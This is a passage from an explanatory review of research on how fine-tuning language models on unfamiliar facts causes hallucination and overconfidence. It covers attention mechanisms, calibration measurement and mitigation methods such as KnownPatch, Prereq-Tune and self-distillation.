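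*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes how a network combines the two clues. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which weights the tokens of the text and passes on information mainly from those with the most weight. Some heads attend mostly to the subject and bring up facts about it, including facts the question didn't ask for. Others attend mostly to the words that express the relation, such as "plays the sport of", and bring up many answers of the right kind. The network adds up these contributions, and the correct answer gets support from both kinds of head.

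### How obscure facts shift attention

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, work out what happens when this balance shifts. They use a simplified network with one layer and one attention head, in which the score of an answer y is

score(y) = A × m(y, name) + (1 − A) × m(y, question words)

Here A is the share of attention on the name, and m is how strongly the network associates an answer with that part of the question. The better the network has stored a fact, the larger m is for the correct answer and the name.

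In an invented example, the question words add 2 to "actor", a common occupation. Konopka's name adds 4 to "geneticist" if the network has stored the fact weakly, and 8 if it has stored it well. All other associations are zero.

| Attention to the name | Geneticist, weakly stored | Geneticist, well stored | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 15% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

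"Actor" scores higher than the weakly stored fact once attention to the name falls below a third, and higher than the well-stored fact once attention falls below a fifth. The associations are the same in every row, so the fact is still in the network when the answer is wrong.

Training moves attention towards the part of the question that better predicts the training answer. Ghosal and colleagues measure this for each part t as

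relevance(t) = m(correct answer, t) − Σ p(y) m(y, t)

where p(y) is the probability the network currently gives to answer y. Two of their training questions concern the actors Vanessa Angel, who is fairly well known, and Edwin Wallock, who is obscure. Angel's name itself supports "actor", so training on her raises attention to the name. Wallock's name supports nothing in particular, and the network can predict "actor" better from the word "occupation". Training on him therefore shifts attention to the question words. Because the same words appear in questions about other people, the shift lowers attention to their names too.

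To test this on a real model, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with seven billion parameters on questions about countries, sports and occupations. Every training answer was "USA", "soccer" or "actor". One training set asked about popular subjects and the other about obscure ones. None of the test questions had those answers, so a model that had learned only to say "actor" would get every occupation question wrong.

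The model trained on popular subjects answered 44.5% of the test questions correctly, and the one trained on obscure subjects answered 37.4%. The second model also attended less to the subjects' names. The two did about equally well on the most popular fifth of test subjects, but the first did better on less popular ones, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

Popularity is only a rough guide to what a model knows, so the obscure subjects may not have been new to it. A small simulated network could recall every fact in its original format before fine-tuning, but training it on the rarer facts still gave accuracy about 10% lower than training it on the common ones. This fits the damage that Gekhman and colleagues saw from WeaklyKnown examples.

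### One unfamiliar attribute

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025; conference version 2026), Dang, Hu and colleagues measured how far errors spread when one type of fact is unfamiliar. They invented 3,000 people with names such as Darreus Hsiao, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They first taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model about 2,000 of these people by continuing its pre-training on reworded biographies. They used half of the 2,000 for known examples in fine-tuning and kept the other half for testing. The remaining 1,000 did not appear in the model's training data until fine-tuning.

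The baseline model trained on known facts of all four types. In each of four other runs, the researchers replaced every training fact of one type with an unknown one. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the test people and on real questions from EntityQuestions.

| Unfamiliar type in training | Birth year | Death year | Major | University | Real questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 54.9 | 65.0 | 51.9 | 44.2 | 19.9 |
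| Birth year | 25.2 | 61.8 | 51.3 | 43.0 | 17.9 |
| Death year | 52.1 | 32.2 | 51.1 | 42.6 | 16.8 |
| Major | 53.9 | 62.7 | 24.4 | 44.5 | 16.5 |
| University | 52.8 | 63.5 | 50.8 | 17.9 | 14.3 |

Accuracy on the unfamiliar type fell by more than half in every run. It fell by about 1.5 points on average for the other three types, and by about 3.5 points for the real questions. The other invented types probably lost less accuracy because the training data still contained known examples of them. Even on the unfamiliar type, the models did not guess every time. Guessing at random among the 50 possible majors would be right about 2% of the time, well below the observed 24.4%.

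The result for real questions is harder to interpret because the baseline answered only 19.9% of them correctly, even though the researchers had picked questions from the HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown categories. Much of the damage to real-world recall had therefore probably happened before the unknown facts had any effect.

Larger models lost a greater share of their accuracy on the unfamiliar type than the small model did. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 81%, and one with 32 billion parameters lost 74%. The comparison is loose because the researchers trained the larger models for one epoch at a lower learning rate. When they repeated the experiment on the small model with real facts from EntityQuestions, it lost 37%.

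In Dang and colleagues' runs, longer training made little difference to the damage within the unfamiliar type. The average loss was 52% after one epoch, 53% after five and 49% after twenty. The model had learned about half of the unknown training facts after three epochs and over 95% after twenty. In Kaplan and colleagues' standard run, by contrast, held-out accuracy fell as the model learned the new facts. Attention could shift towards the question words before the model stores any of the new answers, so the early damage in Dang and colleagues' runs looks more like a learned guess than a gradual build-up of interference.

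Dang and colleagues also varied the share of one type's facts that were unknown, from 5% to 100%. They either kept the type's remaining known facts in the training set or removed them. With the same number of unknown facts, accuracy was consistently lower when the known facts were removed. On the real questions, a small number of unknown facts sharply lowered accuracy if they were the only examples of their type, and adding more then made little difference.

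A lack of practice with that type of question could explain part of this, but it is probably not the main cause. If it were, removing the known examples should have immediately caused most of the drop in accuracy on that type. Instead, accuracy fell almost in a straight line as the number of unknown facts rose. Another explanation, from Ghosal and colleagues' account, is that each known example pushes attention back towards the name. In their tests on ordinary question sets, training on a random half of the data worked almost as well as training on the most popular half, and much better than on the least popular half.

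The linear equation from Gekhman and colleagues' mixtures uses only the total number of fitted unknown examples, so it would not capture this effect. A developer could filter out nearly all of a dataset's unknown facts and still leave a small group of questions, such as ones about drug doses, in which every answer is new to the model.

### Measuring attention to the name

To look for the cause, Dang and colleagues added up the attention on the tokens of the person's name. They averaged this total over the test questions and a band of layers (12 to 24 in the small Qwen model), then compared the result with the baseline model. As the share of unknown facts rose, accuracy and attention to the name fell together. Both fell faster when the researchers removed the known examples of that type.

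Attention weights are only correlational evidence unless researchers intervene on them. Low attention to a name might cause a wrong answer, or the same training might cause both.

Dang and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their values before training. Accuracy then fell much less on the unfamiliar type and on the real questions. On the real questions, however, attention to the names fell further than it had without the penalty, even though this drop was the supposed cause of the lost accuracy. The penalty also restricts everything the attention layers pass on, including information unrelated to the name. The result is good evidence that changes in these layers' outputs contribute to the damage, but weaker evidence that reduced attention to the name does.

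The model may also attend less to a name because the name no longer registers as familiar. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified internal signals that distinguish familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones and altered them at the last token of the name. This changed how much later layers attended to the name in two Gemma models and one Llama model. If fine-tuning distorts a stored subject until it registers as unfamiliar, this interference could reduce attention to the name.

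### Known facts at the end of training

Training on known facts raises attention to names, so Dang and colleagues tried putting some known facts at the end of training, a method they call KnownPatch. These made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the training data, and all the earlier examples were unknown facts, covering all four types. For comparison, they trained another model on the same examples in random order.

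With 20% known facts at the end, the model was nearly as accurate on the invented people as a model trained only on known facts, and slightly more accurate on the real questions. The model trained in random order did worse on both. Even 5% at the end worked much better than the same 5% mixed in. Attention to the names was also higher with KnownPatch.

The late examples did not include the test people, so they could not have retaught the model those facts. When the known examples left out one of the four types, KnownPatch still substantially improved accuracy on that type. The facts must have survived the earlier training in some form, and the last stage made them easier to recall. This fits a habit of guessing that a few hundred examples can reverse. Palit and colleagues similarly brought back old facts by removing one large component of the weight change.

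### Shared wording or shared meaning

Gekhman and colleagues found damage on types of question absent from training, but their experiment did not show what the affected questions had in common with the training ones. Dang and colleagues separated two possibilities, shared wording and shared meaning. They used questions that require a short chain of reasoning, such as whether a person's birth year is odd. For each one they wrote three variants:

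- one with almost the same words and the same meaning;
- one with similar words and a different meaning, such as whether the birth year is even;
- one with the same meaning in different words, such as whether the year of birth falls "under the category of odd values".

Other reasoning questions about the same attribute were the case where both wording and meaning differed. The researchers trained on the original question about unknown people, then measured how much lower accuracy was on each variant than after training on known people.

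| Test question compared with the training question | Shared tokens | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The same question about other people | 100% | 25.6% |
| Same meaning, similar wording | 97% | 18.8% |
| Different meaning, similar wording | 89% | 16.6% |
| Same meaning, different wording | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different meaning, different wording | 52% | 5.9% |

Changing the wording cut the damage by about two-thirds, while changing the meaning hardly affected it. Even the small effect of changing the meaning may come from wording, because the variants with a different meaning also shared fewer tokens with the original.

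The questions about odd and even years both depend on recalling the birth year, so "different meaning" here still involves the same kind of fact. Because both need the year, the comparison also suggests that training did not simply erase it, since the model was much better at using the year when the question used unfamiliar words.

Shared wording may also explain why training on unknown facts in one reasoning task hurt performance on plain factual questions more than on other reasoning tasks. The plain questions shared 70–73% of their tokens with the training task, compared with 59–62% for the other reasoning tasks.

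### New words in unrelated answers

The experiments so far only count wrong answers. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, traced some wrong answers to a single training text. For example, after learning a fanciful passage in which people associate joy with the colour vermilion, a model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this priming, a term from psychology for the effect of a recent experience on later responses.

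They repeated the test with 1,320 texts, each built around one of 12 keywords for colours, places, jobs or foods. They taught the model one text at a time during other training and measured priming as

priming score = average of [P(keyword) after / P(keyword) before]

The average covers prompts on the same theme, such as other sentences about colours. A high score can overstate the practical effect, because a word that becomes a hundred times as likely may still be rare. However, the vermilion example shows that models do produce the word.

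Priming was much weaker on other themes, so "vermilion" seldom appeared in answers about jobs or countries. One would expect this if the model had learned a new answer to questions of a certain form without tying it closely to the subject. Pletenev and colleagues' model, which answered "Alençon" thousands of times after learning ten facts, may have had the same problem.

The probability the model gave the keyword before training predicted how strong the priming would be. If that probability was below about one in a thousand in the original text, learning the text usually caused priming, and above that level there was little priming. The relationship was already visible after the model had seen a text three times, with 20 batches of other training between showings.

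Sun and colleagues then rewrote the texts that caused the most priming, adding intermediate explanations to make the keyword less surprising. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama. This is better evidence that surprise contributes to priming than the correlation alone. But surprise alone may not be enough. In an earlier study, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), a false claim that mammals appeared 79 million years ago led a model to use "79" for their running speed, but randomly jumbled sentences had much less effect.

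Another remedy was to discard the largest 8% of parameter updates. In PaLM 2, this cut the median priming score by 96%, while the model still learned the text. It is unclear why this works. Sun and colleagues expected priming to grow as the model memorised the text, and it did in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma. They say they still don't understand the mechanism.

### Similar questions and similar subjects

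Kaplan and colleagues' interference account and the attention account concern different kinds of overlap. Kaplan and colleagues changed the subjects' names but not the question, while Dang and colleagues' rewording test kept the type of fact and changed the question. Both changes greatly affected the damage, so both mechanisms may operate.

Neither account fully explains the evidence for the other. In Ghosal and colleagues' simplified network, the vectors for different names are perpendicular, so the interference formula predicts that facts about one person won't damage answers about another. Obscure facts still do harm in this network, through the question words. But a general shift of attention away from names does not explain why name-like towns did far more damage than random identifiers in the same question.

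Another run by Kaplan and colleagues suggests that attention was not the main cause in their setting. They trained only the feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately and hold much of a model's factual knowledge. Held-out accuracy ended at 78.2%, almost the same as after ordinary training, whereas training only the attention layers had reduced accuracy only a little. Zucchet and colleagues also found that attention patterns hardly changed while their small network forgot old facts.

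These results don't fully rule out the attention account. Attention layers work on the output of earlier feed-forward layers, so the attention weights they compute can change even when their parameters are frozen. Half of the training facts in Kaplan and colleagues' run were also already known to the model, and by Ghosal and colleagues' account those would have shifted attention back to the names. Training only the attention layers on a type of fact that is wholly unfamiliar to the model would be a harder test of the account.

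Interference may also have contributed to the damage in Dang and colleagues' experiments. Their 3,000 people shared 250 surnames, so many of the unknown people had names similar to those of test people. The two largest falls on other question types were between birth years and death years, which have similar questions and the same kind of answer. Both accounts would predict this, but the falls were only about three points and could be due to chance.

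The two kinds of overlap may be hard to separate. A language model's representation of a name depends on the words before it, so two subjects may have more similar keys when their questions are worded similarly. Palit and colleagues' shared shift works through such a component, common to all questions about one attribute. If so, the damage would be greatest for similar names in similar questions, but none of these experiments varied the names and the wording together.

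## How can a test tell learned facts from confident guesses?

Accuracy alone cannot show what fine-tuning has done to a model. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 test questions correctly before fine-tuning and 50 after. It may have lost ten facts, or it may have lost 15 and guessed five more answers correctly. It may also still know all 60 facts but have learned to say "I don't know" to ten of those questions.

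### Four sets of questions

To separate these outcomes, a test needs questions on which they lead to different answers. Four sets cover the main ones:

- Trained facts in new wording are facts the base model did not know, asked in a way that the training set did not use. They show whether the model stored something it can use.
- Held-out known facts show whether training damaged what the model already had.
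- Held-out unknown facts are real facts that the base model could not produce and that training did not include. They show what the model does when it lacks the answer.
- Invented subjects are people or places that do not exist. Any specific answer about them is a guess, and only declining is correct.

The base model may have stored some of the held-out unknown facts without being able to recall them, so a correct answer about one of them could be a recovered fact rather than a guess. Using invented subjects rules this out, but a model might decline to answer about an invented name just because the name is odd, so the test needs real subjects too.

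For each question, the tester records whether the model answers correctly, answers incorrectly or declines to answer, and how confident it is. "I'm not sure, but perhaps London" counts as an answer with low stated confidence.

Kaplan and colleagues used part of this design. They separately scored known training facts, unknown training facts and held-out known facts. They used isolated facts, such as a state's capital, so that learning one was unlikely to help with another. Their main runs had no test set of unfamiliar questions, so they could not measure how often the model guesses.

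The table gives the pattern that each outcome predicts, compared with a control model fine-tuned in the same format on known facts only.

| What training did | Trained facts, reworded | Held-out known facts | Held-out unknown facts | Invented subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored the new facts | Mostly right | No change | No change | No change |
| Stored only the training sentences | Wrong, but right in the original wording | No change | No change | No change |
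| Taught the model to guess | Wrong, apart from lucky guesses | No change, unless guessing displaces recall | Fewer declined, more wrong | Fewer declined, more wrong |
| Damaged old facts | Right or wrong | More wrong | No change | No change |
| Taught the model to withhold | More declined | More declined | More declined | More declined |

The control matters because any training set full of direct answers may stop a model from declining to answer, whether or not the answers are new to it. This may have happened to Pletenev and colleagues' model.

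A real model may show several of these patterns at once. The test also does not show whether the wrong answers on held-out known facts came from interference or from a spreading habit of guessing.

### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented. Each set has 100 questions, and confidence is the average probability the model assigns to the answers it gives.

| Question set | Control: right / wrong / declined | Control: confidence | Trained on new facts: right / wrong / declined | Trained on new facts: confidence |
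|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained facts, reworded | 4 / 56 / 40 | 30% | 70 / 28 / 2 | 85% |
| Held-out known facts | 95 / 3 / 2 | 90% | 80 / 19 / 1 | 88% |
| Held-out unknown facts | 4 / 56 / 40 | 30% | 5 / 92 / 3 | 70% |
| Invented subjects | 0 / 55 / 45 | 28% | 0 / 97 / 3 | 68% |

Overall accuracy rises from 26% to 39%, which looks like a success. The separate sets show that the model learned, forgot and started guessing.

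It gets 70 of the trained facts right, but a few of those answers may be luck. On the held-out unknown facts, it guesses right 5% of the time. If it has stored a share s of the trained facts and guesses the rest at the same rate, then

s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.70

so s is about 0.68. It has also lost 15 of the held-out known facts, and nearly all of those losses became wrong answers instead of refusals.

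The answers to unfamiliar questions show that the other model is guessing. It declines only three of the held-out unknown questions, while the control declines 40. Its confidence in its answers rises from 30% to 70%, but it is right about as rarely as before. The same change appears on questions about invented subjects, so recovered facts cannot explain it.

If neither model ever declined, as often happens when no training answer does, only the confidence figures would reveal this change. (With 100 questions per set, a difference of two or three points could easily be chance.)

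### Three kinds of confidence

Researchers measure confidence in several ways, and the results can differ for the same answer. In the earlier birthplace example, a model with no information about a person gives London a probability of 40%, Paris 30%, and Rome, Madrid and Vienna 10% each.

One measure is the probability the model gives the answer, which is the product of the answer's token probabilities. Many studies use the average token probability instead, so that long answers don't score low just for being long. If the model gives the first token of a three-token answer 40% and each of the other two 100%, the product is 40% but the average is 80%.

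Another measure is agreement across samples. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sample 50 answers to each question and use a second model to group the ones that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count together. The tested model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group.

The sampling temperature affects this measure. At a temperature of 1, the model in the birthplace example outputs "London" about 40% of the time. At 0.5, the setting in SliCK, it would output "London" 57% of the time if each city were a single token.

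The third measure is the certainty the model expresses in words, such as "I think" or "I'm about 60% sure". Most readers will take an answer with no qualification as certain.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

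ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

An ECE of zero means that confidence matches accuracy in every bin. This invented case has 100 answers in three bins.

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 |
| 60% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 |
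| 40% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.08, or 8 percentage points. The model is overconfident in the top two bins, but the ECE alone doesn't show this, because underconfidence of the same size would give the same figure.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence is useless for spotting errors. The model in this case got 63% of its answers right. If it had given every answer a confidence of 63%, its ECE would have been zero, but its confidence would not have helped testers decide which answers to trust. Testers therefore also need to measure how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

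Combining familiar and unfamiliar questions can also hide calibration errors. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to each of 100 answers and gets all 50 familiar questions right, but only 20 of the 50 unfamiliar ones. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so its ECE is zero. But the ECE on each set is 0.30, because the model is underconfident on familiar questions and overconfident on unfamiliar ones. The four sets therefore need separate calibration figures. For questions about invented subjects, no answer is right, so the ECE equals the average confidence.

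### A 40% guess stated as fact

Suppose the model answers "London" for all 100 people in the birthplace example, assigns each answer a probability of 40%, and is right 40 times. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero.

A user who asks about one of these people sees only "She was born in London." If a plain statement counts as 100% confidence, the model's wording has an ECE of 0.60. Nakkiran and colleagues note that fluent answers do not inherently convey certainty.

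Better calibration does not guarantee fewer false statements. In simulations reported in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the data, made a model less well calibrated but in some cases halved its hallucination rate. A developer who wants fewer false statements has to count them as well as measure calibration.

### Overconfidence about unseen people

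Zucchet and colleagues ran something close to the invented-subject test while pre-training their small network, using 16,000 invented people who never appeared in the training data. The network couldn't decline to answer, so they used its loss and the spread of its predictions to look for overconfidence.

In the birthplace example, the baseline is a loss of 1.42, the loss of a network that has learned only how common each city is. If a network instead picks a city for each person at random, in the correct overall proportions, and gives that city a probability of 90% and the other four 2.5% each, it answers "London" for 40% of people and "Paris" for 30%, as it should. But it is right for only 28% of people, and its average loss is 2.69. A loss above the baseline can therefore reveal overconfidence that a count of the answers would miss.

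The network's loss on unseen people rose above the baseline shortly after the plateau ended, so it became overconfident about them as soon as it began to learn facts about other people. The result held when the researchers gradually increased the number of people in training.

The network was still less confident about unseen people than about those in its training data, so a confidence threshold could catch some of its guesses.

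Zucchet and colleagues suggest that this gap would narrow if a network of the same size had to store facts about more people, because the representations of their names would move closer together and an unseen name would be harder to distinguish from a stored one. They left this for later work. If they are right, the overlap that lets new facts damage old ones may also make a model confident about people it knows nothing about.

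The overconfidence appeared during pre-training, so SFT is not its only possible source. Because of it, fine-tuning on new people starts from confident wrong predictions. The researchers think that the network needs many training steps to correct these predictions, and that it loses much of its old knowledge in the meantime.

### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

Nakkiran and colleagues give a reason to expect good calibration from next-token training. Suppose a model is 70% confident in its answers to a group of questions but gets only 60% right. If the loss counts only whether each answer is right, lowering the confidence to 60% would cut the average loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Training should make this improvement if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

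SFT uses the same loss, so the argument also applies to it, but only for questions like those in the training data. The argument provides little assurance once a model has memorised a small training set, which would make it consistent with Zucchet's result.

The team's measurements mostly fit their argument. In over 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, while many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident.

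To see which stage of training was responsible, the researchers compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version after SFT, and a version after SFT and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. The DPO version was badly calibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better, so some of the overconfidence in finished chat models may come from preference training.

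In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Olmo 2 on TriviaQA, measuring confidence by average token probability. Olmo 2's developers publish checkpoints from successive stages of post-training, and each one they examined was less well calibrated than the base model.

The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. SFT increases a model's confidence in its phrasing, which could raise the average token probability without increasing its confidence in the fact. Grouping answers by meaning removes most of that effect.

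The table gives the ECE for the fully post-trained versions on TriviaQA. For the last column, Tan and colleagues had the base model score the post-trained model's answers by average token probability.

| Model | Average token probability | Spread of sampled meanings | Confidence stated in words | Same answers scored by the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
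| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

No measure of the post-trained models' own confidence was well calibrated. The base models' scores were much closer to the actual accuracy, so the post-trained models were confidently giving answers that would have received low confidence scores from their base models. On Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, even the base models' scores had an ECE of 0.23 to 0.32.

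*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) used SFT to train six models on translation, questions about a supplied passage and school mathematics, and tested 12 confidence scores for each combination of model and task. It used the prediction-rejection ratio to measure how well each score ranks outputs by quality. The ratio is based on how much the average quality of the remaining outputs improves when the least confident ones are discarded first. A ratio of 1 matches a perfect ranking, and 0 is no better than discarding at random.

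After SFT, the ranking was worse in 112 of the 216 combinations and better in 104. The change was statistically significant in 43 of the worse cases and 47 of the better ones. Scores based on probability tended to become overconfident, while those based on agreement tended to become underconfident. Before SFT, one model correctly said with a confidence of 0.39 that lightning can strike the same place twice. After SFT, it said with a confidence of 0.70 that lightning never does.

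Much of the change may come from the models learning the task. Before SFT, some of them were just continuing text, so their confidence scores may have meant little. The ranking got worse from the first epoch to the last in 110 of the 216 combinations, but only two of those declines were significant.

### Do unknown facts make a model more confident?

In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sorted the training examples by whether the model already knew them, which none of these comparisons does. They found that unknown examples improved calibration. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about elementary science, using six training sets of equal size that ranged from all unknown to all known. The more known examples a set contained, the more overconfident the model became. Replacing even a fifth of the unknown examples with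 known ones made calibration worse.

When the model was trained on known examples, its accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising and ended above 85% on average for both right and wrong answers. With training on unknown examples, confidence and accuracy rose together. After 600 steps, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the model trained on known examples.

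This probably happens because the model already gets the known training questions right, so the loss keeps pushing its confidence towards 100%. On an unknown question, the loss penalises the model for being sure of its first choice. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in three other models, in full fine-tuning as well as LoRA, and on medical questions with free-form answers. But removing known examples from ordinary training sets did not reliably improve calibration. Deleting a quarter of them improved it on one dataset and worsened it on another.

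The finding is evidence against the idea that training on unknown facts teaches confident guessing, but doesn't refute it. The test included both familiar and unfamiliar questions, so the ECE could have improved overall while the model became overconfident on questions it could not answer. Science questions also differ from isolated facts about obscure people, because learning one answer may help with another. The model's calibration may also worsen once it has memorised the unknown answers.

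Studies of training methods often don't test stored knowledge on its own. *PRISM*, for example, aims to reduce overconfident claims, but its factual tests supply five retrieved passages with each question, so the scores depend on how well the model uses the passages as well as on what it has stored.

The missing experiment would fine-tune one model on known facts and another on the same number of unknown facts, then measure confidence on all four question sets after every epoch. If Wang's result holds for isolated facts, the model trained on unknown facts should be less confident about invented subjects. If Zucchet's result holds, that model should become more confident about them as it stores the new facts, so a test that stopped after the first few epochs could miss the change.

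## How can fine-tuning teach new facts without damaging old ones?

A model that has learned a fact, such as Ron Konopka's profession, should be able to state it when the question is worded in a new way and in other contexts, such as completing a sentence about his career. It should also be able to draw simple inferences from the fact, such as that Konopka was a scientist.

Failure to draw an inference from a fact doesn't prove that the model hasn't learned the fact. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this in 2023 with small models that could state the birth month of every invented person in their training data. After fine-tuning on 25,000 examples of judging whether someone was born in an even month, the models still failed on other people unless they first wrote the month down. They also couldn't name a person from their details unless the training text had given the details before the name. GPT-4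 and Llama 3 had similar trouble in May 2024, though both are now old models. A fair test would let the model write out the fact before drawing the inference, and would score reversed questions separately.

Studies of forgetting often use a lower standard. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, measured new learning by accuracy on the training questions themselves.

### Why one wording teaches so little

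In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much the wording of the training text matters. They pre-trained small networks from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six facts. They then fine-tuned the networks on questions about half the people and tested them on questions about the other half, whose facts had appeared only in the biographies.

| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered correctly |
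|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five with different wording, in the same fixed order | 41% |
| Five with the same sentences, shuffled | 70% |
| Five with different wording, shuffled | 96.6% |

The network trained on one biography per person had memorised the text. When it read a biography, it predicted the first token of each fact correctly over 99% of the time. A larger network and more than a thousand passes through the data did not solve the problem.

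To find out why, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read facts from the network's internal activity. When the network had been trained on one biography per person, a classifier could identify a person's employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name appeared. The network had apparently tied the employer to the preceding sentences about the person's birth and education, which are missing from a bare question. After training on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, a classifier could identify all six facts almost perfectly right after the person's name.

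A single question-answer pair has the same weakness, because only one sequence of words leads to the answer. The percentages themselves may not apply to SFT, since these networks learned the facts during pre-training. But Allen-Zhu and Li report that Jiang and colleagues later confirmed the findings on a pre-trained 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

A developer can apply the finding through continued pre-training, which resumes next-token training on ordinary documents before SFT, and include several rewritten versions of each document. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest using a small model for the rewriting, since the task doesn't require knowledge of the facts. Even translating the biographies into French raised accuracy to about 40%.

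They also found two ways to help the model answer questions about facts that appear in only one wording. Adding differently worded biographies of some people improved its answers about others who had only one. Mixing question-answer pairs about half of the people into pre-training raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even when each person had only one biography. The model seems to have learned from the questions how to store facts in a form it could retrieve.

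Rewriting documents makes new facts easier to use, but it doesn't protect old ones. Dang and colleagues' small Qwen model had learned about invented people from reworded biographies. After fine-tuning, it answered only about a fifth of the questions about real facts that it had previously known at least partly. Zucchet and colleagues cite *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2024), by Ovadia and colleagues, as evidence that fine-tuning adds knowledge ineffectively in practice.

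### Teaching the facts before the task

Rewording can also serve a different purpose, which is to stop SFT from demanding facts the model doesn't have. Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, propose a method called Prereq-Tune that teaches the facts first and the task second. It uses two LoRA adapters, which developers can attach or remove:

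1. The first adapter, K, learns the facts behind the SFT answers from short statements, each in several wordings.
2. The developers freeze K and train a second adapter, S, on the SFT answers themselves.
3. They remove K and keep S.

If θ₀ stands for the base model's parameters, the second step trains S to minimise

loss(θ₀ + K + S)

on the task, while the finished model uses θ₀ + S. During the second step, the model already has the facts it needs, so S can lower the loss by learning to retrieve them and has little reason to learn to guess. The hope is that S will then retrieve facts from the base model in the same way.

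The finished model has therefore not learned the new facts. When Liu and colleagues asked it about the invented subjects in its training data, it answered 4.0% of the questions correctly, about the same as a model that had never seen those subjects. A model trained on the same data with ordinary SFT answered 58% correctly.

Because the facts were invented, the researchers could give different versions of K different facts about the same person. One version might contain only Avery Linwood's birth year, and another only the birthplace. The researchers trained S to write a biography matching each version, so S had to rely on whatever K contained.

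They tested the method on Llama 3 8B. For biographies and medical answers, they trained only on invented subjects and used an automated checker to score the claims. For short questions, they mixed invented and real facts.

| Training | True claims in biographies | Claims per biography | True claims in medical answers | Short questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT on real data | 32.7% | 20.8 | 69.9% | 46.4% |
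| Same data as Prereq-Tune, but without the first step | 15.4% | 20.6 | 64.4% | 45.0% |
| Prereq-Tune | 45.3% | 16.0 | 74.4% | 47.9% |

The second row shows that the invented data was harmful by itself, so the gain came from teaching the facts first. Prereq-Tune also produced shorter biographies, which tends to raise the share of true claims. But the averages imply that it reduced false claims per biography from about 14 with ordinary SFT to about nine, while true claims stayed at about seven. Prereq-Tune still did best when the researchers varied the length of the biographies. Its gain on short questions was only 1.5 points.

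A developer who wants the new facts could leave K attached. In one test, Liu and colleagues trained two new adapters on conflicting facts about the same invented subjects, such as whether Mira Telka is an astrophysicist or an architect. With either adapter attached, the model gave the matching answers about 95% of the time, even though S had never been trained with that adapter. The questions covered only invented subjects, so the test does not show how an attached adapter affects old facts.

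### Staying close to an earlier copy

Kaplan and colleagues tried to add new facts to the model itself without damaging old ones. Their method, self-distillation, penalises the model for moving its predictions too far from those of a saved copy of itself, the teacher. The training loss is

loss = next-token loss + λ τ² × average KL(teacher ‖ model)

The last term measures how far the model's predictions are from the teacher's, averaged over the tokens in the training batch. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and τ is a temperature that adjusts both sets of probabilities before the comparison. In the main runs, λ was 1 and τ was 0.5.

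The researchers first trained the model on known facts for one epoch and saved a copy as the teacher. They then trained the model on the usual mixture of known and unknown facts with the penalty applied. Using the untouched base model as the teacher instead slowed learning and gave the lowest accuracy on held-out known facts, probably because the base model had not learned the answer format. Copies saved after later epochs protected old facts less well than the copy from the first.

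The teacher doesn't know that Bergadena is in Greece, so the two parts of the loss conflict on that question. A short calculation shows why the model can still learn the answer. If τ is 1 and t(y) is the teacher's probability for answer y, the loss on this question is lowest when the model's probabilities are

p(correct answer) = [1 + λ t(correct answer)] / (1 + λ)

p(any other answer y) = λ t(y) / (1 + λ)

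Suppose the teacher gives Italy 30%, Greece 10%, and six other countries 10% each. With λ at 1, the best compromise gives Greece 55% and Italy 15%. With τ at 0.5, as in the main runs, the best compromise gives Greece about 60% and Italy about 22%. Greece becomes the top answer in both cases, whereas ordinary SFT would keep pushing its probability towards 100%.

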